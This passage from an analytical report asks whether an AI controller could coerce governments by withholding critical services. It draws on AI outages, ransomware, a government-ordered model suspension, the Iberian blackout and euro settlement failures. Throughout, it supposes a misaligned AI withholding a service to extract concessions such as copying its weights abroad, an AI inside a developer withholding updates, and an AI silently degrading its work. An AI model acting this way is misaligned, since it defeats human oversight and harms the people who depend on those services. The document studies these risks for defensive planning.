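In *Outage Chaos*, an article for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mir (2026) blames such disruption on over-reliance on a few cloud firms. That explanation fits the failures of late 2025, and perhaps Microsoft's in 2026, better than the FAA's or Chase's, which began in their own systems. The FAA is still the sole provider of American air traffic control, so more competition among cloud firms would not have let the planes take off.

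Accidents like these are weak evidence about the time to substitute. Hardly anyone starts a weeks-long migration during a fifteen-hour outage. Customers wait because the owner wants them back and has engineers working on the repair. Most people got through those hours without severe damage, so each failure does set a minimum for the time to harm. A controller that stopped the same service on purpose would not want to repair it and might obstruct anyone who tried.

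### When AI services go down

Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports a study of American data from Downdetector by its owner, Ookla. Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily complaints. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

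Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days. Part of that rise comes from the method. Claude drew almost no complaints before July 2025, which lowers its median for the whole period, so as its users multiplied, even a moderately bad day could exceed ten times the median. The other three services had 12 such days between them. ChatGPT had only two, and its typical daily complaint count was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier. The figures are good evidence that AI services fail often, but weak evidence of how long outages last.

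On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that all three rarely go down at once. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic reported errors at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and a fix at 9:16, OpenAI marked its problem as resolved at 9:15, and Grok was back at 10:05.

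Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the companies gave different explanations. SpaceXAI said its computing centre in Memphis had suffered an outage, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 and took 34 minutes to fix, and it later recorded another period of errors. Nobody has publicly confirmed a common cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds, and Cloudflare said its services were running normally.

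Claude and Grok may well have failed together because of a data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) records that in May Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of the site, whose chips SpaceXAI owns. If that link explains the failure, it left any business that had bought Grok as a backup for Claude with neither that morning. There is less evidence that ChatGPT's failure was connected. Some users suggested that people locked out of the other two had overloaded it. OpenAI's error began 80 minutes after Anthropic's, which fits that explanation, but a routing error can happen without a surge in traffic.

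Coincidence is also more likely than it sounds. At the rates Ookla found for early 2026, Claude would have a bad day on 39 days out of 90 and ChatGPT on two. If their problems were independent, both would have a bad day on the same date about once in a hundred days. Failures within the same three hours would be much rarer, so the overlap is still some evidence against coincidence.

All three services were back within hours, so the episode did not show how people manage during a longer outage. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without language models for four working days. The volunteers put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards in their writing. They often underestimated how long work would take without AI. Some asked other people for help,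 and two found that more useful than a chatbot.

The worrying answers for anyone counting on people as a fallback came from those who wrote code. One student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. A junior developer said he could not catch a bug. But the ten volunteers knew that the ban would end on the fourth day, so they had good reason to postpone hard work. The study is better evidence that skills fade than of what people could do if they had to.

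### Ransoms

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand money to unlock them, often after copying data that they threaten to publish. Unlike an outage, such an attack includes a demand and a promise, so it is closer to the minister's case. The best-known American attacks on a company that ran something much of the country needed are those on Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare.

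| | Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Change Healthcare, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Function | About 45% of the East Coast's fuel | About 15 billion health-care transactions a year, including claims and payments |
| Substitutes | Trucks, ships, local stocks, one stretch of pipe run by hand | Rival clearing firms, paper claims, emergency loans |
| Return of service | Restart after five days, normal some days later | Most pharmacy claims in about two weeks, the main claims service fully in about nine months |
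| Ransom paid | About $4.4 million | About $22 million |
| Scale of the loss | Fuel worth roughly $210 million a day, at $2 a gallon | $3.1 billion in costs to the owner in 2024 |

Colonial shut down its pipeline itself after criminals locked computers in its business offices, because it feared that the infection would spread to the pipeline's controls. An operator that no longer trusts its systems may shut down a function that the attacker does not control. Colonial paid the ransom within a day, but the decryption tool it received was so slow that the company relied largely on its own backups. More than 10,000 filling stations ran dry, many of them because drivers rushed to fill their tanks, so the shutdown caused harm sooner than it otherwise would have.

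Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, was one of several firms that pass claims between healthcare providers and insurers, but hospitals could not quickly switch to another. In an American Hospital Association survey that March, 94% of hospitals reported financial damage, and about two thirds said switching was difficult or very difficult. UnitedHealth lent doctors and hospitals around $9 billion. The loans helped practices survive longer without Change Healthcare's service, but did not replace it.

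The payment also did not secure the stolen data. The gang that took the $22 million apparently cheated the partner who had carried out the attack. That partner still held the data, and a second gang demanded money for it. In the economic models' compliance condition, *a* (the chance that giving in works) was therefore lower than UnitedHealth must have hoped.

The condition also explains why firms pay anyway. If refusal would certainly have cost UnitedHealth $3.1 billion, a $22 million ransom would be worth paying for even a 0.7% chance of avoiding that cost. But the company paid and still incurred most of the cost, because rebuilding systems takes months whether or not the criminals cooperate. Payment could have prevented only a loss far smaller than the total damage, and nobody knows the exact amount.

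Criminals keep their ransom demands low enough for a frightened company to meet. A controller that wants its weights copied abroad is demanding a much larger concession, so ransom payments are weak evidence that people would agree to it. They are better evidence that small demands made separately to many firms are dangerous.

In April 2022 criminals locked systems at Costa Rica's finance ministry, and later at other agencies. They demanded a $10 million ransom, then doubled it, and the government refused to pay. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recall in *Sovereign by necessity?* that it declared a national emergency. The main tax and customs systems stayed down for about two months, and customs staff went back to paper. Taxes and customs are functions with a single provider, and their loss did real damage, but the country could get by on paper forms for weeks.

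Refusal has become the usual response elsewhere too. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists for victims, reported that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. The share was 19% among clients whose data the criminals had stolen without locking any systems. Coveware's clients are not a random sample, and the figures mix very different crimes, but one would expect such a fall as companies kept better backups and learned not to trust criminals' promises.

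### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model at the time, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a restricted-access model with the same underlying abilities and fewer safeguards. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for every customer and that its other models would remain available.

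The order to block foreign access also shut out Americans because everyone shared one service and sorting users by nationality was impractical, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*. Customers had little reason to expect the order, since the president had signed a separate order ten days earlier that made government vetting of new models voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

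The government said it was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the flaws the model had found were minor and that other public models could find them. On 26 June the government let selected American users regain access to Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies among them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that it came back with stricter safeguards, which redirected some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

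Most of the developers studied had already moved to Opus 4.8. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 people who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and examined their pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) on GitHub.

| | Fable 5 available, 9–12 June | Suspended | Restored, 2–15 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests naming Fable 5 | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |

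During the suspension, 74.6% named Opus 4.8, and users had switched within a day of the order. The developers each opened 5.0 pull requests a day while Fable 5 was off, compared with 4.8 before its release and 5.2 after its return. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 was estimated to raise the share of changes merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The study therefore found no clear loss, although Opus 4.8 had scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark.

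The measure is crude, however. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them had merged 95%, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. More than nine in ten were already being merged before Fable 5 existed, so there was little room for improvement. The measure would also miss the loss if a developer accepted poorer code from the older model.

An earlier withdrawal, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, had a similar result. A study summarised in *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' work on GitHub. Less experienced developers did slightly better without ChatGPT, though the number of problems that developers marked as solved fell noticeably. The study covered only a short period, when far less work depended on chatbots.

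Businesses that had built the withdrawn models into their operations fared worse in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that they stopped in the middle of tasks, usually without notice or any remedy under their contracts. Continuity plans had assumed that a provider might break down and then fix the fault, but here the provider was working normally and the law forbade it to resume service. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, quotes software-security executive Chris Wysopal, who argued that the withdrawal also hurt defenders, because companies used the same models to find flaws in their own code. Nobody has reliably estimated these losses.

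This case supports the broad-control side. The order stopped two models completely, but customers could still do most of the work with other providers and older models. Coping was also easier because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have reorganised their work around it or dismissed anybody who could do without it. Most developers switched to another model from the same company, and they would have had to move to a rival if the order had covered every Claude model. On 3 September, according to ITPro, errors affected Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 at the same time, so customers could not replace one of these models with another.

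In June, the pressure fell on Anthropic rather than its customers. Bove recounts that the company had resisted government requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. By the time the government lifted the order, Anthropic had tightened the safeguards and agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the government's ability to switch off its best product was a serious worry for investors. The government cited national security, and the new safeguards addressed its stated concern, so it is disputable whether this was coercion. But the episode shows that stopping a service can extract a concession from its provider even when users hardly suffer.

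Woodward and Rogoyski treat the order as a chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's sense and expect other countries to look for alternatives. They compare it with satellite navigation, where the United States could deny other countries its GPS signal. That possibility alone led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, but these took many years to build. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that more than a handful of countries could train frontier models, and suggest that the rest combine guarantees of access with models they can download and run themselves. Chinese firms publish several of the leading downloadable models, and China could stop releasing new versions.

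### The Pentagon and its supplier

In early 2026, months before the June order, the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the department and its partners could then no longer use Anthropic's products, so the government, rather than Anthropic, ended the service.

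In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one, although a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

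That argument concerns what a supplier could do, whether or not it has done it. A company that can change or restrict a model after delivery could, in principle, withhold it at a bad moment, and so could anyone else with the same access. That might include a misaligned AI system inside the developer, if it helped write the updates and nobody checked them properly. The designation is therefore useful evidence that a government can take service denial seriously as a threat, although that government was concerned about a company run by people, who can sign contracts and appear in court.

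The department responded by buying from several suppliers. Roytburg reports that the department said in June it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since the dispute and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". Using several suppliers protects it from a dispute with one of them, but less reliably from flaws that their models share.

The claim also allows a rare estimate of how long a large organisation needs to replace an AI provider. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that weekend that the department had thrown Anthropic out three months earlier, yet up to a third of the work had still not moved. At that pace, the whole change would take four to five months, and the last third is probably the hardest to move. The department had an obvious interest in making the change sound quick. It also had time to plan and could choose among rival companies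 that wanted the work.

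## Grid balancing and payments clearing as test cases

People who think control of one function is enough for coercion usually cite grid balancing and payments clearing because both are urgent. A power grid that loses its balance fails within minutes, and an economy whose banks cannot settle with one another is in trouble within days. The Pentagon, by contrast, could spend months replacing an AI supplier because most of the work could wait. Whether control of either function would be enough depends on which parts of the work AI systems perform and whether people could take those parts back in time.

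### How operators balance a grid

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must produce almost exactly what customers use from moment to moment. Engineers read the balance from the grid's *frequency*, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which they hold near 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The generators in large power stations spin in step with it. If customers draw more than the stations supply, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning machines, and they slow down:

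fall in frequency (Hz per second) ≈ 50 × shortfall / (2 × stored energy)

If the machines on an isolated grid store 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy and a fault removes 1.5 gigawatts of supply, the frequency falls by 0.25 Hz each second. On the European mainland, automatic switches begin to disconnect customers at about 49 Hz. If nothing else responded, this grid would fall from 50 Hz to that level in four seconds.

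Four seconds is too short for a manual response, so operators arrange the response in layers. The times in the table are for mainland Europe.

| Layer | Fully active within | What provides it | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in spinning machines | No delay | Every large generator | Nothing |
| Automatic reserve | 30 seconds | Controllers at individual power stations and batteries | Very little |
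| Centrally directed reserve | About 5 minutes | A signal from the operator's control system | Very little |
| Manual reserve and dispatch | About 15 minutes | Control-room engineers, with software | Forecasts and recommendations |
| Scheduling | Hours to a day ahead | Electricity markets and the operator | Forecasts, and bids for some battery owners |

The automatic reserve that acts in the first half-minute has no central controller. Each power station's own controller measures the frequency locally and adjusts the station's output without waiting for an instruction. Mainland operators keep enough of this reserve to cover the sudden loss of 3 GW.

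The slower layers do have a centre. A *system operator* monitors its whole area and tells power stations what to do. In Britain this is the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which instructs generators and other providers to raise or lower their generation or consumption (*Volta programme*, a NESO presentation on its control room). ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators, has 40 members in 36 countries, so most of those countries have only one (ENTSO-E, 2026). Neighbouring grids can send power to an operator in difficulty, but a neighbour's control room probably could not start directing its power stations at short notice.

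If a scheduling system stopped, power stations would keep following their last instructions, and problems would arise only as demand moved away from the scheduled output. If demand rose by 3 GW over an evening hour and the operator held 1.5 GW of reserve, the reserve would last about half an hour. On a quiet night it might last several hours. Losing the part of balancing that AI is most likely to take over would therefore take longer to cause harm than the four seconds in the first example.

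### What AI does in control rooms

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is becoming essential to managing the American grid and that companies are adopting it faster than they are learning to guard against its failures. When a bank's model fails, a customer may get a needless fraud alert, but when a utility's AI-enabled control system fails, the power may go out. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course.

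The operators' documents describe a more modest role for AI so far. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a source of forecasts and real-time recommendations for human operators. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a report from an international body of power engineers, lists forecasting, maintenance planning and decision support. Latief's *UK’s NESO partners with Alphabet’s Tapestry on Grand Optimiser project* (2025) reports that NESO, in Britain, is working with Alphabet's Tapestry project on a tool to improve dispatch.

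Software was sending instructions to power stations before the current wave of AI. In Texas, a program recalculates about every five minutes how much each generator should produce and sends out the results. It solves a fixed mathematical problem, so engineers can check its answer or run the program on another computer. AI is used mostly to supply its inputs.

An AI system that only advises operators can withhold its advice, but they can still do the work without it. The British trade body techUK reports in *How can the energy sector leverage AI to deliver consumer benefits?* that AI forecasts of solar output save NESO about £30 million a year in balancing costs. This suggests that losing the forecasts would cost roughly £80,000 a day on average, which no minister would make a concession to avoid. Some days would be much worse, and an operator caught out by a bad forecast would have to call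 on its reserves, but older forecasting methods would still work.

Direct control by AI is further along on the customers' side. In a trial with National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, Emerald AI's software cut the power use of a cluster of 96 AI chips by more than a third in under a minute. The load was tiny, but a program that did the same for many large data centres would control a significant share of the grid's flexibility. If that service stopped, the operator would need the same amount of reserve from somewhere else.

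The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) reports that the number of balancing instructions from NESO's control room rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000, as wind farms, batteries and other small sources replaced a few big power stations. Operators want more help because this makes the work harder to do by hand. Suppose four engineers each need two minutes to give an instruction by telephone. If the 3 GW for the evening comes from large stations that can each add 200 megawatts (MW), they need 15 calls and finish in about eight minutes. If it comes from batteries of 5 MW each, they need 600 calls and five hours, but the reserve lasts only half an hour, so the crew is a good fallback only on the grid with large stations.

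Real grids are somewhere in between, and an operator can instruct batteries in groups with simple, non-AI software. But that software has to exist, and the staff have to know how to use it. An operator whose fallback is a telephone list may not have noticed that its grid can no longer be balanced by phone.

Engineers still have final command of the grid, and European law is meant to keep it that way. The EU's AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity as high-risk, and requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt such systems. *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025), an independent review whose final report came out in September 2026, recommends moving to AI-enabled operation and setting clear governance for increasing autonomy. The expectation that AI will have more authority over the grid in a few years therefore agrees with official advice,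 at least in Britain.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33 Spanish time, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost demand at 25.6 GW in Spain and 5.9 GW in Portugal, the entire load of both countries at that moment. It was Europe's worst blackout in over twenty years.

The cause was excessive *voltage*, the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines. Some equipment on a grid pushes voltage up and some holds it down, and engineers control it by adjusting what they call *reactive power*. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the investigators' final report, Spain ran short of the means to hold voltage down. In the half-hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the network. Operators damped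 the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage.

At about 12:32 the voltage began to rise quickly. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power, which holds voltage down, only in proportion to the power they were producing, as Spanish rules then allowed. When their output dropped, they absorbed less. Protective equipment disconnected plants near Granada, then near Badajoz, then in several regions at once. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and triggered more. Spain lost over 2.5 GW of generation in 78 seconds, and by 12:33:24 its last link to France had disconnected.

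That loss was smaller than the 3 GW that mainland reserves are meant to cover, so a shortage of power alone would probably not have brought the system down. The automatic defences, which cut off customers when frequency falls, worked as designed but could not stop a failure that began with high voltage. Engineers also had equipment in reserve that would have lowered the voltage, but it had to be switched on manually. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for the press, only about 58% of its capacity was connected when the voltage began its final rise, and there was no time to connect the rest.

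Restoration took most of a day. Power stations capable of a *black start*, meaning they can start without outside electricity, were supposed to rebuild the grid in separate islands. Several black starts failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring regions. France and Morocco also supplied electricity. Portugal's grid was whole again by 12:22 a.m., about twelve hours after the collapse. Spain's transmission system was back at about 4 a.m., and the Spanish operator had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m. (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

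Trains stopped, traffic lights went out and telephone networks failed across much of the peninsula. Spain's main employers' federation estimated the cost at about €1.6 billion, around 0.1% of annual output. The Spanish press linked several deaths to the blackout, including three members of a Galician family killed by generator fumes.

None of the causes the investigators listed involved AI, and nobody was making a demand. The blackout is still good evidence about two parts of the chokepoint argument. Balancing is indispensable, and no fallback can restore a collapsed grid before harm begins, because harm begins at once and restoration takes half a day or more. A controller able to cause such a collapse could make a frightening threat.

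The blackout also shows a difficulty with keeping people as the fallback, because manual switching was too slow. The investigators recommend that operators automate it, and they are surely right, since drills would not make engineers fast enough. The automation can be a simple device at each site that reacts to the local voltage, as the controllers for automatic reserve react to frequency. Hundreds of such devices can fail together if their settings are wrong, as happened with protective settings in Spain, but no single system controls them all, so none can withhold switching across the grid. If operators instead have one AI system direct every site, switching would be just as fast, but it could be withheld everywhere at once.

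### What the rules require of grid operators

European law has required fallbacks since a 2017 regulation on electricity emergencies. Each system operator must have plans to defend the grid and to restore it. It must keep a second control room elsewhere, with its own power for at least 24 hours, and be able to move there within three hours. Operators, distribution companies and important generators must have telephone links that work for 24 hours without outside electricity. Power stations that offer black starts, meaning they can start up without power from the grid, must test this ability at least every three years. American reliability standards are similar and allow two hours to get backup control fully working.

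Spain and Portugal were subject to these rules, and the fallbacks worked only in part. The system operators' telephones kept working, but voice links failed at distribution companies and generators, and some black-start units were hard to start. The investigators now want joint exercises and more realistic black-start tests every three years, and communications that do not depend on public telephone networks. "Fictional", Shelby's term for a fallback that exists only on paper, is too strong for Spain's restart plan because parts of it succeeded, but the plan fell short of what a minister relying on the rules would have expected.

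The requirement for a second control room is meant to protect against fires, floods and power cuts. If both rooms run the same AI system, switching rooms does not help when that system refuses to work, just as adding a second reseller of one model does not add a second provider. The rules would need to require that the backup room can run the grid without the main room's AI system. The UK government comes close to this by asking for "credible fallback options", including a return to less autonomous operation.

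Grid balancing is indispensable, but AI cannot currently withhold it. If AI forecasts and recommendations disappeared, operators would have enough time to replace them, as long as engineers still knew how to work without them.

### How banks clear and settle payments

A payment between customers of two banks involves three kinds of work. In *messaging*, the payer's bank sends an instruction to the other bank, often through Swift, a cooperative that connects banks around the world. In *clearing*, a central system or the banks check the instructions and work out who owes what. In *settlement*, money moves between the two banks' accounts, usually at a central bank, and the debt ends.

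Banks can settle each payment separately or settle only their net totals. Suppose that on one day bank A owes bank B €100 million, B owes C €90 million and C owes A €80 million. Under *gross settlement*, each payment goes through in full, so €270 million moves, and A has to find €100 million before anyone else can pay. Under *net settlement*, the system adds up what each bank owes and is owed at the end of a cycle, so A pays €20 million and B and C receive €10 million each.

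Netting greatly reduces the cash banks need, but no payment is final until the cycle ends, so if one bank fails before then, others are left short. When a gross system breaks down, payments stop immediately, but a net system has some slack because the banks can add up the day's messages later, as long as a record of them survives.

The euro area's main gross settlement system is T2, which the European Central Bank (ECB) runs with the central banks of Germany, France, Italy and Spain. A related system, T2S, settles securities trades. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* records an average of 431,067 euro payments a day through T2, worth €1,933 billion in total, which adds up to the euro area's annual output about every eight working days. T2 normally settles payments in the order they arrive, as long as the paying bank has the money.

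Thirty-one retail payment systems also settle through T2, as does EURO1, a private system for large payments. A bank that loses T2 can still send payments through EURO1, but the banks in EURO1 need T2 to settle what they end up owing. Counting operators would therefore be misleading, because T2 supplies its own substitutes, like the tank that feeds both pumps in NASA's handbook.

### Where AI sits in the payment system

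AI has little visible role in settlement itself. The ECB's list of changes to T2 in 2025 and 2026 covers message formats, preparations for a digital euro and fallback messaging for critical banks if their network provider fails. None of the changes lets AI make decisions, and people from the five central banks decide together what to do when something breaks.

Banks and card companies use machine learning to detect fraud, so AI directly affects whether individual payments go through. A suspicious payment may go to a human investigator, but many never do, and instant payments leave no time for human review. TIPS, the ECB's instant payment system, completes 99.99% of its payments within five seconds, and a receiving bank has only that long to refuse one. AI therefore has more power to refuse in banking than in a grid control room, where an engineer can ignore its advice.

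The power is spread across banks, however. A model that began rejecting everything at one bank would stop only that bank's payments. The bank could also turn the model off and go back to fixed rules, such as a limit on payments to new recipients. Britain's banks reported that they stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, or about £4 million a day, by all methods. At that rate, a few days without AI checks would cost the whole industry a modest sum. Criminals would soon notice and losses would rise, but the bank would have had time to install another model.

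The remedy depends on keeping the old rules working and having a lawful way to process payments without the model. European law only partly supports this. Financial firms must have plans for leaving a technology supplier that supports a critical function. But the AI Act's list of high-risk uses in finance expressly excludes fraud detection, so AI that can block a payment is not subject to the strict human oversight duties that apply to AI in electricity supply.

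In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of financial firms' uses of AI made fully autonomous decisions. That figure is probably too low now, because the survey was done before AI agents became common. It also measures uses rather than payments, so an automated fraud check that handles millions of transactions counts the same as a tool that drafts memos.

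### The euro settlement outage

On Thursday 27 February 2025, a piece of storage hardware failed and took down T2S and T2. Its backup failed with it, a combination the manufacturer regarded as unprecedented. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reconstructs the day from interviews and the ECB's messages to banks. T2S crashed shortly after 8 a.m. in Frankfurt and T2 about two hours later. Settlement resumed at 6 p.m. and ran until midnight, and staff worked into the early morning to clear most of the backlog. The ECB's annual report gives an outage of about ten hours for T2 and eight for T2S, but Reuters' times imply the reverse.

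Much of the delay came from a wrong diagnosis. The crisis managers blamed the shared database and feared that switching to the second site would copy the error there, so staff searched through transactions while the systems were down. They found the broken hardware only in the afternoon. The switch began just before 4 p.m., and settlement was running again about two hours later. Time to substitute therefore consisted of two parts:

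*S* = time to find the cause and trust the backup + time to switch

The ECB took roughly eight hours to decide to switch T2S over and two more to do it. International standards, which European law applies to the most important payment systems, call for plans that can restore critical systems within two hours. The ECB roughly met that target if the clock starts at the decision to switch, but the banks had been waiting since the morning. The software problem that stopped T2 on 6 July 2026, described in PYMNTS's *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*, took less than an hour to resolve. A similar incident had occurred a week earlier, so engineers presumably knew where to look.

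If an AI system announced a strike, people would need much less time to diagnose the problem, though they might distrust a restored copy, as the ECB's staff distrusted the second site. If the system degraded its work without saying so, diagnosing the problem could take longer than fixing it.

At 11:30 a.m. the crisis managers opened an emergency channel for critical payments, but banks had to enter each transaction by hand, and only a few dozen went through. On an average day in 2025, banks marked about 6.8% of payments, or roughly 29,000, as urgent. The channel could therefore handle the handful of payments that might have spread trouble to other currencies and markets, but not a normal day's urgent payments.

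The harm was limited. More than 15,000 Greeks, mostly elderly or poor, got their welfare payments late, and many Austrians got their salaries or pensions late. Some of a Dutch broker's clients paid interest on loans that had not arrived. But the next day was the last working day of the month, when millions of people expected to be paid. Alistair Milne, an economist at Loughborough Business School, told Reuters that if the outage had lasted until then, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers on trust, as Irish shopkeepers did when they accepted cheques in 1970.

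Time to harm for payments thus depends on the calendar. It may be several days in the middle of the month and less than a day on the eve of payday. It is also getting shorter for securities, because Europe plans to cut the time between a trade and its settlement from two business days to one in October 2027. PostTrade 360's *T2 and T2S outage made for scare over FMI resilience* asks whether a failure like February's would then leave enough margin to protect customers.

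The operators' main measure, availability, does not distinguish one long outage from many short ones. T2 was available 99.8% of the time in 2025, above its target of 99.7%. If that target applies to all of T2's 22.5 hours on each of 255 working days, it permits about 17 hours of failure a year. Seventeen separate one-hour outages would cause little disruption, but a single 17-hour outage could stop payments for most of a payday.

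One fallback, TIPS, has improved since the outage. It had only an hour of partial disruption that day, and by December 2025 it handled 3.8 million euro payments a day, so T2's 431,000 daily payments would add about 11%. The general limit of €100,000 on each instant payment ended in October 2025. More than 70% of T2 payments are for €50,000 or less, and banks could probably send many of those through TIPS instead. The largest transfers would be harder to move, because banks kept about €106 billion available in TIPS during the working day that December, while T2 settles €1,933 billion a day. Banks also fund their TIPS accounts from T2, so they could not easily top them up during a T2 outage.

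Losing payment settlement would cause severe harm over days rather than minutes, and at present AI could not withhold it. AI could block payments at individual banks, but those banks have other ways to screen payments. The fallback in February 2025 worked before severe harm set in, though with less than a day to spare.

### Skills that the fallbacks depend on

Almost every fallback described here assumes that somebody knows how to run the function without the usual system. The UK government warns that people may lose this ability while remaining formally responsible. Its example is a control-room operator who answers for the security of the network but cannot meaningfully question an AI system that weighs thousands of variables a second.

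Evidence on how quickly people lose skills after handing tasks to AI comes mostly from other kinds of work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% in the months after it. The study only compared two periods, and the doctors may have been busier in the second. Even so, a fall of a fifth within a few months, in a skill the doctors used every day, is a reason for concern about skills such as restarting a national grid, which most engineers will never do outside an exercise.

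A drill every three years may not be enough to keep a crew ready. If an operator replaces a tenth of its control-room staff each year, then just before the next drill about 27% will have joined since the last one and never practised. If the operator stopped working by hand, over half the staff would have no experience of manual operation after seven years. More frequent drills would help with the first problem, but the second is harder because the people running the drills would eventually have no experience either.

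However, human skill matters less in some places than its defenders suppose. Operators could not have stopped the Iberian cascade once it was under way, and clerks could not enter 400,000 payments a day by hand. People need to keep the ability to notice that something is wrong, disconnect the system responsible, and start a simpler automatic one. That requires fewer people than running the function manually, but the simpler system must be kept up to date, which costs money every year and brings no benefit in most years.

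### What would turn either function into a chokepoint

The largest change for the grid would be letting AI send orders instead of suggesting them. The UK government explores a future in which AI agents represent every power station, battery and flexible customer and coordinate continuously, so that the energy system largely runs itself. It calls this a deliberately stretching scenario and does not predict it. Even then, the agents might come from many makers. The danger would be greatest if they were copies of one model, or if one system set the terms for all of them, because the automatic reserve would then depend on that model or system.

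Authority to send orders would still not be enough if engineers could disconnect the system and switch to another within the half-hour or so that reserves last. The controller would also need the backup control room to run on the same model, or the engineers to no longer have another way to instruct thousands of small sources. Ordinary decisions to save money could bring all of this about. An operator might let its older dispatch software lapse because nobody had used it for two years, and none of the rules on buildings, telephones and black starts would clearly forbid that.

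Payments would become a chokepoint through fraud screening rather than settlement. Settlement has a single operator for each major currency, but its software follows fixed rules and central bankers control it. AI can already refuse payments during fraud screening, but many banks do their screening separately. The risk would rise if most banks bought screening from one supplier, which would then be a common gateway to a settlement system with no full substitute. In 2025 Swift added AI to the fraud-screening service it sells to banks. The service is not such a gateway, because banks can screen payments in other ways. It would come closer if regulators required a particular kind of check on every payment, with no exception for emergencies.

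AI could also disrupt payment settlement through software maintenance. A software update caused the two T2 outages in the summer of 2026. There is no sign that AI was responsible, but an AI system that wrote and installed T2's updates could shut T2 down, much as an AI system inside a developer could withhold a model. The system maintaining T2 would lose most of that leverage if an engineer reviewed each update and could restore the previous version.

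Operators can measure how close they are to this kind of dependence by occasionally working without the AI system and recording how long it takes to return to normal operation. Based on techUK's figure for solar forecasts, going without them one day a month would cost NESO about £1 million a year. Once AI dispatch is in use, a day without it would cost more. The operator would learn most from the exercises that went badly.
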